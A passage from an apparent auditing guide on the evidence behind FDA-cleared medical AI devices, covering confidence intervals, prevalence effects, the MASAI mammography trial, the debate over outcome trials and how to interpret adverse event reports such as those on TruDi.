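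An auditor should classify a test by what the company did, because the headings in a summary are a poor guide to the kind of evidence. ScreenPoint puts its test on 9,122 exams under "Non-clinical performance tests", and the machine-written digest on Innolitics describes the evidence as "Bench testing only", but the images came from real patients at clinics in seven EU countries and the US.

### How precise a sensitivity figure is

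Among the summaries that gave a sample size, Wu and colleagues found a median of 300 cases, and Lin and colleagues found the same median in a later and larger set of devices. Suppose that 60 of 300 cases have the condition and the program detects 54 of them. Its sensitivity is 90%, but another 60 patients would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

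[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share detected, *n* is the number of positive cases and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 80% to 95%. The program might miss one case in 20 or one in five.

The 240 negative cases do not narrow this range, because sensitivity depends only on the positive ones. The total of 300 cases can therefore make the estimate seem more precise than it is. If a subgroup has 10 positive cases and the program detects nine, the sensitivity is again 90%, but the range runs from about 60% to 98%. A company would need nearly 400 positive cases to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within three percentage points.

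In the summary that the FDA published for Transpara 2.1.0 in November 2024, ScreenPoint lists test exams from several ethnic groups, including 37 cancers in Black patients and 27 in Turkish patients. The company concludes that the results "do not show any deviations for specific sub-groups", but it gives no results for any ethnic group. If the program had detected 24 of the 27 cancers in Turkish patients, its sensitivity would be 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 96%, so a group that small could hide a serious weakness. The summary's table of exams also contains an error, since it lists 529 exams in total for white non-Hispanic patients but 728 without cancer.

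A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were in the test. It does not account for a reference standard that is often wrong, or for differences between the test hospital and other hospitals. Adding more cases from the same hospital narrows the interval without reducing either problem.

### Why more alarms are false in ordinary use

Companies usually test on a larger share of positive cases than a hospital would see, as Aidoc did in its aneurysm test, and this makes alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. They have good reason to, because if 1% of patients have a condition, a company would need about 6,000 patients to find 60 positive cases. The next table shows the results for 1,000 patients when sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

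| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The program is equally accurate in every row. At 20% prevalence, as in the 300-case test, most alarms are correct. At 1%, a doctor has to check about 11 false alarms for every correct one and may reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

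In the test of Transpara version 2.1.0, 750 of the 5,730 two-dimensional exams (13%) showed cancer. At the strictest of the three settings in the summary, the program had 80.8% sensitivity and 97% specificity, so about 80% of the exams it flagged would have been cancers. In the MASAI trial, about seven or eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that radiologists found at screening or that appeared before the next round. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 17% of the program's flags would be correct.

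Even that estimate may be too high, because it depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same in a screening program. ScreenPoint's test set included exams from diagnostic assessments as well as screening. Women who come for assessment may already have a lump, and cancers that form a lump tend to be easier to see. An auditor should therefore check both how many positive cases the company used and how it chose them.

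### What reviews of the record have found

Wu and colleagues published an early audit of AI device evidence in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. It covered 130 devices that the FDA had authorized from January 2015 to December 2020, fewer than a tenth of the number now on the list, so the results are best treated as historical. In a later account of the study, they report that 126 devices had only retrospective evaluations. None of the 54 devices that they considered high-risk had a prospective one. They assigned the risk levels themselves, using an FDA proposal, so "high-risk" here does not mean class III. The summaries for 59 devices gave no sample size, and only 17 device studies mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

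Wu and colleagues write that 93 devices lacked public information on whether testing took place at more than one site, and that 41 devices had a reported number of sites. Those add up to 134, four more than the total of 130, probably because the 93 include four of the 41 that had been tested at a single site. If so, 89 summaries gave no number of sites, and 37 of the 41 that did gave more than one.

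The team also ran an experiment to test whether the number of sites matters. They used a leading design for reading chest X-rays to train three models to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), each on patients from a different hospital: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, Stanford Health Care and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They tested each model on patients from all three. Accuracy was substantially lower on patients from hospitals other than the one where a model was trained. On the Beth Israel patients, the gap in AUC between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two.

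The gap was therefore 1.8 and 4.5 times as large for the outside models. The main text of the 2022 account describes these factors as drops in accuracy, but the footnote shows that they are increases in the gap. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to differences between the hospitals' patients. Equipment, technicians' practices and image formats also vary between hospitals, and the experiment cannot separate these possible causes. Because it tested research models rather than a cleared product, it shows a risk that single-site testing can miss, but not how many marketed devices have the problem.

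Other early reviews found similar gaps. Mihir Khunte and colleagues examined 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA had cleared between 2008 and 2021. Allegretto reports in *Do AI validation studies leave out key information* that 64.2% of the summaries mentioned validation on clinical data, but only 4% described the participants' demographics. A later analysis of more than 500 devices found that about half had no reported clinical validation data, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

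Windecker and colleagues went further by recording study designs for the 505 devices, out of 903, that reported a clinical performance study.

| Design | Devices | Share of the 505 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retrospective | 193 | 38.2% |
| Prospective, not randomized | 41 | 8.1% |
| Randomized | 12 | 2.4% |
| Not specified | 259 | 51.3% |

Prospective and randomized studies together cover 53 of the 903 devices, or 6%, compared with 3% in the 2021 audit. That difference is weak evidence of improvement, because the design is unknown for more than half of the studies and the two teams may have classified designs differently. Only 145 of the 505 studies gave information by sex, and only 117 by age.

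Windecker and colleagues acknowledge that some devices, such as software that generates work lists, may not need a clinical performance study. They looked only at the FDA's website and did not examine the quality of the reference standards. The labeling problem in Transpara's summary could also affect their count. If a company describes a test on thousands of patient images as "non-clinical", one researcher may record no clinical study while another records a retrospective one. A device recorded as having no clinical performance study may therefore still have been tested on patient data.

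### Three devices tested on patient outcomes

Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a stricter standard by looking for prospective trials registered in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov. Of 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a linked trial. Twelve of the trials had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had patient-centered outcomes, which the team defined as including death, major illness, daily functioning and quality of life. Accuracy or a similar measure was the main endpoint in 28 trials, and three measured processes such as workflow. The trials were fairly small, with 25 enrolling 500 people or fewer. The team classified four of the supposedly prospective trials as retrospective.

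These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers searched. They used a program to scan the FDA's summary pages for ClinicalTrials.gov identifiers and checked the results by hand. They also searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, by device name and outcome terms. But the 34 trials, including all three outcome trials, came from identifiers in the FDA documents.

The regulation on summaries does not mention registry numbers, so a company can run a registered trial and leave its number out of the summary. The team could not open every summary in full. A summary also dates from before clearance, so it can't report a trial that began afterwards. This is a particular problem for outcome trials, which researchers often run once a product is in use.

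The undercount appears to be real. Windecker and colleagues examined a list a third smaller and found 53 devices with a prospective or randomized study. Some of those studies may never have been registered, but the comparison shows that 34 is too low a count of devices with prospective testing.

The other check is MASAI, which has a ClinicalTrials.gov number and began enrollment on 12 April 2021. ScreenPoint mentioned no registered trial in its summary for version 1.7.0, dated three weeks later. Abulibdeh and colleagues found no trial conducted solely in one country outside the US, although the location of one trial was unknown. MASAI took place entirely in Sweden, so it is almost certainly missing from their 34.

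Including MASAI would probably not change the headline figure of three, because its main endpoint, the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, does not clearly fit the team's definition of a patient-centered outcome. Including it would change the figures for radiology, where the team found only three trials for 1,059 devices.

The study also has no comparison group of devices without AI, as the paper acknowledges. The same search on ordinary scanners and catheters cleared in the same years might find just as few trials. The paper instead compares AI devices with drugs and implants, which it says "cannot be adopted without proof of clinical impact". That is doubtful for implants, because Windecker and colleagues found that all the implantable AI devices on their list had come through the 510(k) route, which does not require such proof.

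A comparison group would show whether the FDA requires less evidence for AI devices than for other devices. It would not help a hospital determine whether a particular product benefits patients, because the hospital needs evidence about that product even if other devices lack it too.

### What the MASAI trial found

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or screening supported by the AI program Transpara. According to Lund University, Transpara's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each exam in the AI group, and the program also marked suspicious areas for them. The main endpoint in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) was the rate of interval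 cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was an interval cancer rate 20% higher than with double reading, or a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of the interval was just below 1.20, so the AI method passed.

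The same interval includes 1.00, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* still has "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in its headline, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also presents the 12% as an achieved reduction. The figure correctly describes the women in the trial, but using it to claim what AI will do elsewhere leaves out that the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

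The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but its value to patients is less clear than it seems. Going by the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening in the AI group and 260 in the other group, which was almost the same size. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the roughly 75 extra cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some may have been slower tumors that doctors would otherwise have found a few years later. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women received treatment they didn't need. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two. The trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

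Even so, this is far more informative than a test on stored cases. The researchers compared the whole process, including how radiologists reacted to the program, with existing care, and they counted cancers that screening had missed. They also showed that AI could reduce the reading workload without raising the false positive rate.

*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software in the trial as Transpara 1.7.0, which the FDA cleared on 2 June 2021 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2021). The FDA cleared it as an aid for physicians to use while reading an exam, with a warning that it does not replace their own review. But in the Swedish trial, the software was also used to choose which exams would get a second human reader.

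A US hospital can't simply apply the result to its own practice. One radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram in the US, so there would be no second reading to remove. MASAI did not test the most relevant comparison, which would be one radiologist with Transpara against one without it. The FDA had also cleared a newer version of the software, 2.1.0, by the time the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. That version has changed algorithms and a new feature that compares an exam with earlier ones.

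### Should clearance depend on outcome trials?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that companies will rarely run outcome trials unless required to. Investors reward clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it has improved anyone's health. A trial is expensive and might produce a disappointing result. The researchers propose retrospective testing on diverse data before clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and outcome trials of at least 2,000 people afterwards.

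Under this plan, a company could sell its device after clearance while running outcome trials, as long as the FDA could enforce the obligation to run them. The plan is stricter before clearance, when the FDA would require companies to register prospective trials for all class II and class III AI devices, including low-stakes software such as image noise reduction.

The proposed trial sizes would not work for every device. With 1,000 women in each group, a screening trial like MASAI would find about two interval cancers per group on average, too few to compare. Even MASAI was too small to confirm the drop it observed, from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. For an 80% chance of confirming a drop of that size, researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group. A stroke trial could be much smaller because death and disability are common after a stroke, so a single minimum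 would be too low for some devices and needlessly high for others.

Critics of heavier requirements emphasize the harm caused by delay. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty*, accepts that many devices lack robust clinical evaluation, but warns against slowing progress or "mandating an ineffective remedy". RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) describes a petition, drafted with help from two former senior FDA officials, that calls the existing US regulatory routes burdensome for fast-changing AI. The article cites a review that found 97% of ophthalmology AI devices were available in the European Union and 8% in the US. It also notes that Europe and Australia authorized DermaSensor, a device for detecting skin cancer, three years before the FDA did.

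These figures show that some products reach European doctors sooner, or reach only them, though some companies may have chosen not to apply in the US. The outcome data needed to tell whether European patients are healthier as a result is missing. But the critics are right that a mandatory trial before clearance would add to any existing delay, and patients would lose out if the device turned out to work.

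The pace of software updates makes the problem harder. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends, as happened with MASAI. Requiring a new outcome trial for every update would give companies a strong reason to leave known errors uncorrected, but never requiring one could let a single good trial support many later versions that behave differently from the one tested. A workable rule would have to specify which changes are small enough that accuracy tests can show the earlier trial result still applies.

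For some tools, accuracy is the right endpoint. If a program measures the volume of the heart's chambers and doctors already know how to act on that measurement, the main question is whether the measurement is correct. A trial that measured deaths would mostly test the treatment that follows. The same reasoning can apply to a program that detects a disease with a proven treatment, provided that it finds the same kind of case doctors already treat and that doctors act on its output.

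That reasoning fails when a program changes who gets diagnosed. Software that finds smaller aneurysms or more early cancers may expose people to surgery or drugs that earlier trials never tested on cases like theirs. It also fails when a program removes a human check, as in MASAI, because the software's standalone accuracy does not show what the remaining reader will miss. There is a good case for requiring a trial in both situations. For a measurement tool, independent testing at several hospitals would usually be a better use of the money.

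## Searching and interpreting adverse event reports

Few AI devices have had a trial like MASAI. For most, the main public sign of trouble after they reach the market is an adverse event report. A company, hospital or patient files one when a device may have harmed someone or could harm someone. Companies write nearly all of these reports, and many reports leave unclear whether the AI played any part.

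### Who must report, and when

Part 803 of Title 21 sets different duties for different groups. The table follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021).

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has asked for in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
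| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Certain malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

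The reporting deadline is counted from when the organization becomes aware of the event. Physicians' offices don't have to report, and individual clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt no one, so the FDA may not learn that a program failed unless someone reports it voluntarily or complains to the manufacturer.

Information "from any source" can require a manufacturer to report an event, under the version in force in June 2026 of eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The manufacturer must also investigate each event, evaluate its cause, and explain why it could not obtain any required information that is missing.

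A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A device "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was or may have been a factor, and the definition covers user error, poor design and misleading labeling. A company can decide not to report an injury if a qualified person, such as a physician or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to it. The company must keep the reasoning on file, where FDA staff can inspect it.

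### When a wrong answer counts as a malfunction

The regulation defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", and the specifications include every claim in the labeling. A manufacturer must report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

This definition works well when a program crashes but is harder to apply when the program runs normally and gives a wrong answer. Suppose the labeling for a stroke program claims a sensitivity of 90%, and the program misses a blocked vessel. If late treatment leaves the patient permanently disabled, the manufacturer has to report a serious injury even if the program is as accurate as claimed, because the miss may have contributed. If a radiologist spots the blockage a few minutes later and the patient recovers, the hospital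 has no duty to report, and the company can argue that there was no malfunction because the claimed sensitivity allows for some misses.

Some hospitals use a definition that seems to capture more of these cases. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* makes a malfunction reportable if it compromises a device's "diagnostic effectiveness" in a way that could lead to serious injury. But staff must first decide whether a wrong answer was a malfunction or an expected error.

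### How to run the search

An auditor now has to check which database to search. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. In June, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Guide* (Chen, 2026) described AEMS as the primary public source of device reports. Yet The Capitol Forum was still using MAUDE in mid-July for its *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), and the FDA says on a page about the new system that it "is implementing" it. Until it is clear whether AEMS has fully replaced MAUDE, it is safest to search both, save the results and record the date.

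The change may also disrupt comparisons over time. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), notes that the new system will no longer support some country and event codes that companies used in their reports. A problem category could therefore shrink or vanish even if the devices have not changed.

The search itself has six steps:

1. List every submission number, product code and product name for the device, along with the names of its current and former makers. Note when the AI function was added.
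2. Search by submission number. This gives the most reliable matches but misses many reports, because reporters often leave the number out.
3. Search by manufacturer and product name, allowing for misspellings and older names.
4. Search by product code and pick out the relevant brands. A code alone is too broad. LLZ, for image-processing systems, covers more than 2,000 authorized products, of which about 160 use AI, according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by a consultancy.
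5. Group reports that describe the same event.
6. Read each narrative and decide whether the AI function was involved.

The dates in the first step matter because companies add AI to products already on sale. A search for TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, returns reports from the roughly three years before it had AI. The product has also changed owners, so a search under one company's name could miss some reports.

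The reporting rules predictably create duplicates. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must then file its own report, so one death can produce two records. Follow-up reports can add more. The hospital's name rarely helps to match these records, because the regulation bars the FDA from disclosing it except in a few circumstances. An auditor has to match them by event date, device and narrative details.

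Conversely, one record can cover many events. The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* describes a program that lets companies report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. According to a *BMJ* study of medical devices in general, the agency has also allowed summary reporting under exemptions that it never made public. Kenner (2026) writes in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that companies wrongly indicated a single event in 11% of these summary reports, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. An auditor should therefore keep separate columns for reports and events.

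### Deciding whether the AI was involved

A report on an AI device may concern a cracked cable, a frozen screen or a wrong prediction. The auditor should classify each event as "AI involved", "AI not involved" or "cannot tell", and note whose account the decision relies on. The table applies these categories to events described by Babic and colleagues and in Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

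| Event | AI involved? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound software attaches the wrong labels to parts of a fetus | Yes, if the reporter is right | The AI's task is to identify those parts |
| Glucose monitor gives a wrong result with an expired test strip | No | The user admitted using an expired strip |
| Heart analysis wrongly comes back negative | No, according to the maker | The company blamed an analyst's mistake |
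| Monitoring platform does not send emergency alerts | Cannot tell | The fault could be in the analysis or in the messaging |
| Surgical system shows an instrument in the wrong place | Cannot tell | The AI maps anatomy and plans routes, but location errors can have other causes |

The "cannot tell" category should stay separate in the results. Suppose an auditor reads 100 reports and finds 20 that involve the AI, 45 that don't and 35 that are unclear. The true share involving the AI could be anywhere from 20% to 55%. Counting the unclear reports as "no" would give 20%, and dropping them would give 31%, but the evidence supports neither choice.

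Unclear reports are common for all kinds of medical devices. In the summary reports that Kenner describes, companies chose "insufficient information" as the device problem in 38% of cases. In 57%, they described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use.

Even complete coded fields can't replace reading the reports. Babic and colleagues cite a related study of reports from 2015 to 2021, in which problems with how people used AI devices were especially likely to involve harm. Its researchers read 266 reports and traced 82% of them to problems capturing data, such as a scanner that stopped partway through an exam. Only 25 (9%) mainly concerned an algorithm error. But 184 of the 266 involved a single model of mammography machine, often because of mechanical faults such as an arm that moved unexpectedly. Without that model, algorithm errors could make up as much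 as 30% of the remaining reports.

Harm to a patient was about four times as common in reports about use problems (10 of 18) as in reports about device problems (33 of 248). For instance, some users of a home heart monitor got a normal rhythm reading while having a heart attack, which the device was not designed to detect. The fourfold difference probably overstates the danger of misuse, because manufacturers often have to report harmless malfunctions, whereas harmless mistakes by users are likely to go unreported.

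### What 943 reports contained

Babic and colleagues were the first to systematically assess MAUDE as a way to monitor AI devices. They found 943 reports for AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023.

| Event type | Reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malfunction | 857 | 90.9% |
| Injury | 84 | 8.9% |
| Death | 2 | 0.2% |

The 823 devices that the paper says "could be linked to" these reports must be all the devices in the search, most of which had no reports. The phrase sounds as if each device had at least one, but that can't be right because two product codes account for 594 of the 943 reports, and the other 349 could cover at most 349 devices.

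The code with the most reports, PEX, had 319, mostly about a bioMérieux laboratory system that had misidentified microbes. The second, NBW, which includes DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, had 275. Together they make up 63% of the total. The next two codes had 101 and 81 reports, bringing the top four to 82%.

These figures conflict with another claim in the same paper. Babic and colleagues write that "less than five devices" account for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for other devices. Four devices can belong to at most four product codes, but the four largest codes in the paper's table hold no more than 82% of the reports, and it takes 12 codes to pass 98%. Babic and colleagues cite a supplementary figure for the comparison. That figure may use a different measure, but they don't explain the mismatch in the main text. An auditor should cite the figures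 from the table and treat the comparison with other devices as unconfirmed.

The event location was missing from all 943 reports, the date from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%. Babic and colleagues also write that 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, but the counts they give (509 blank and 101 marked "no information") come to 65%. Both figures are well above the 43% they found for medical devices in general.

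They are right that the missing data is a particular problem for AI, because a model's accuracy can depend on where it is used and who uses it. But the percentages may not be representative of AI devices as a group. Two product codes account for 63% of the reports, so the percentages mostly reflect how a few companies fill in forms. DarioHealth's customers, for example, were using a product at home, and some refused to help with troubleshooting or never replied to the company.

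Both deaths involved users of DarioHealth's monitor. In November 2018 a user's spouse reported the death to the company and later clarified that it was unrelated to the device. In February 2019 a relative reported the death of another user, who had many health problems, and there was no sign that the monitor had contributed. An audit that gave only the totals would attribute two deaths to AI devices, although the narratives support neither attribution.

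Babic and colleagues also consider some injury reports misclassified. In one, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, but later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked. Babic and colleagues argue that "injury" is inaccurate because the device itself was not the cause. Under Part 803, however, a device counts as having contributed to an injury that results from user error. The label seems correct, because the event type is meant to record what happened to the patient, not whether an algorithm failed.

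### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company and TruDi's maker or distributor, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. Reuters compared adverse event reports from before and after the announcement.

| | Before AI, about three years | After AI, about four years |
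|---|---:|---:|
| Reports of malfunctions or adverse events | 8 | At least 100 |
| People reported injured | 1 | At least 10 |

In most of the later injuries, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery, and both have sued. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

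Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that "a TruDi system was in use" during surgery when something went wrong. It said there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system, its AI and any injury.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. If the risk per operation and the share of problems reported had stayed the same, surgeons would have had to use TruDi about nine times as often to account for the rise. That is possible for a fairly new product, but Reuters does not give the number of operations. Staff may also have become more likely to report problems, especially after hearing about an injury or a lawsuit.

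Even if the risk rose, the AI may not be the cause. According to Acclarent, machine learning identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates a route between two points that the surgeon chooses. An error in an instrument's position could come from the tracking hardware, poor alignment between the patient and the scan, or other software that changed in the same update. The two stroke cases also involved the same surgeon, according to the lawsuits, so they are not independent evidence about the system. The reports justify investigating TruDi, but to reach a conclusion, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version and logs of whether the AI functions were on and what they displayed.

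Reuters also searched for reports on every device on the FDA's list, which then had 1,357 entries. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, and at least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The 8% doesn't measure how often AI was at fault, because some software problems have nothing to do with AI, and a reporter who sees only a wrong result may not mention software at all.

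In another case from the investigation, someone reported that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, "wrongly labels fetal structures". Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report does not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. Reuters dates the report to June 2025 in its article but to June 2022 beside a quotation, so anyone citing it will need to check the original report.

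At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the other cases on how data was displayed, and had told the FDA that some were due to "user confusion." The company did not fully explain each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. It also warns customers in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormalities, which makes it harder to argue that a single miss is a malfunction.

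### Why different searches give different totals

The available counts cover different devices and periods, and they do not form a trend.

| Source | Devices searched | Reports found |
|---|---|---:|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 | 943 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices on the list by July 2023 | 489, for 36 devices |
| Reuters | 1,357 devices, reports from 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 |
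| Hardian Health | Standalone AI software, count from 2026 | 388 |

Lin and colleagues found about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues, although the two groups' lists of devices probably overlap heavily. The reports Lin and colleagues found include 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. They matched reports to devices by submission number, which could explain much of the gap.

The 388 reports are the sum of Hardian Health's figures for ten product codes. The consultancy also lists ten other codes, covering 244 devices, that it says have never had a report. The largest is QAS, the code for triage software, with 83 devices. Yet Babic and colleagues had already found two QAS reports by the end of 2023, one of a malfunction and one of an injury. For QAQ, a code that includes software for predicting low blood pressure, they found seven reports, while Hardian Health lists one. A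 cumulative count should not fall over time, so the searches must have matched reports to devices differently or covered different products. It is therefore safer to say that Hardian Health found no reports for the ten codes than to say that none exist.

Late filing also makes recent counts too low. According to MedTech Dive, a *BMJ* study of about 4.4 million reports on all kinds of devices from September 2019 to December 2022 found that manufacturers filed 71% on time. They filed 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% later than that. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

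The journal's announcement, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at more than 1.2 million. That total appears to count as late the 15.5% of reports with missing or invalid dates, though some of these may have been on time. The percentages of late reports in MedTech Dive come to about 600,000 reports.

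### Why counts cannot rank devices

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

expected reports = uses × serious failures per use × share of failures reported.

The number of MAUDE reports about a device does not by itself show how safe the device is. In the hypothetical example below, device A has ten times as many reports as device B but is far safer.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---:|---:|
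| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious failures per use | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Serious failures | 200 | 200 |
| Share reported | 50% | 5% |
| Reports | 100 | 10 |

The share of problems reported depends heavily on the manufacturer, since manufacturers submit more than 95% of MAUDE reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Hardian Health credits HeartFlow with regularly reviewing its own results and reporting possible false negatives. The maker of RayStation, software for planning radiation treatment, reported small problems more than 90 times. Ranking products by number of reports would penalize both companies for their openness. Babic and colleagues similarly note that the makers of the two products with the most reports in their data may simply be more diligent.

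A device with few reports can still have a dangerous fault. Babic and colleagues found only two reports for the WAVE Clinical Platform, which hospital staff use to monitor patients remotely. In both, the platform had not sent emergency alerts to the right people. No patient suffered severe harm, but another such failure could kill someone.

Even a complete absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Suppose hospitals use a program 10,000 times, it fails seriously once in every 1,000 uses, and people report 5% of those failures. There would be about ten serious failures but an average of half a report. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of seeing no reports would be *e*^−0.5, or about 61%.

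Hardian Health considers three explanations for the devices without reports: nobody uses them, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It concludes that the third is correct, since radiologists readily say they have seen AI make mistakes. Research on medical devices in general supports this. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons for poor reporting, including that staff don't connect an event with a device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon.

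But many AI errors may not be reportable. At the 87.8% sensitivity and 8% prevalence in its clearance figures, Aidoc's aneurysm program would miss about 98 of the 800 aneurysms in 10,000 scans. Radiologists should find many of these when they read the scans. If no one comes to serious harm and the program is as accurate as its label claims, all 98 misses could go unreported without breaching the reporting rules. Hardian Health suggests that reporting a missed cancer should surely be mandatory, but Part 803 requires a report only if the miss may have contributed to serious harm or was a malfunction likely to cause it.

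### Failures that only appear across many patients

Even with better reporting, some failures could not be detected from any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy.

Suppose a device gives 100 patients the same 80% risk of having a disease, but only 30 have it. If the predictions were right, about 80 would have it, and chance would rarely shift that number by more than eight. The device is badly miscalibrated, meaning its stated risks don't match how often patients are ill. Yet a doctor looking at any one of the 70 healthy patients would see nothing that clearly counts as a malfunction.

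A hospital can find an error this large with little data. If the 80% prediction were correct, there would be less than a one in 1,000 chance that three or fewer of the first ten patients had the disease. Smaller errors take many more patients to detect. If the true figure were 75%, a hospital would need about 530 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test.

The same applies to programs that give a yes or no answer. If a stroke program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it will miss 20 of every 100 blockages instead of 10. No one can tell which 10 are the extra misses. Each could fall within the error rate that the company disclosed before sale, and a hospital could carefully investigate all 20 without finding a fault in any of them.

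Errors that mainly affect one group of patients can go unnoticed in the same way. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin cancer program that responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it wrongly flags harmless moles more often in paler patients. A single false alarm would not look unusual, so the pattern appears only when someone compares patients who are alike in every medically relevant way except skin tone.

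Some problems might never produce even a complaint. For example, doctors who find a triage program useless may just ignore its alerts. Babic and colleagues note that poor usability is not ordinarily reportable, so a product could fail completely in practice without a single report.

They conclude that group-level failures would not appear in individual reports. The regulation could still cover some of these failures. Performance specifications include all claims in the labeling, so a company that claims 90% sensitivity and learns that the real figure is 75% has good evidence of a malfunction. Under Part 803, a company may also learn from "any trend analysis" that reportable events call for urgent action. However, these provisions only help once someone has found the pattern, and they don't require a company to compare its program's outputs with what later happened to patients.

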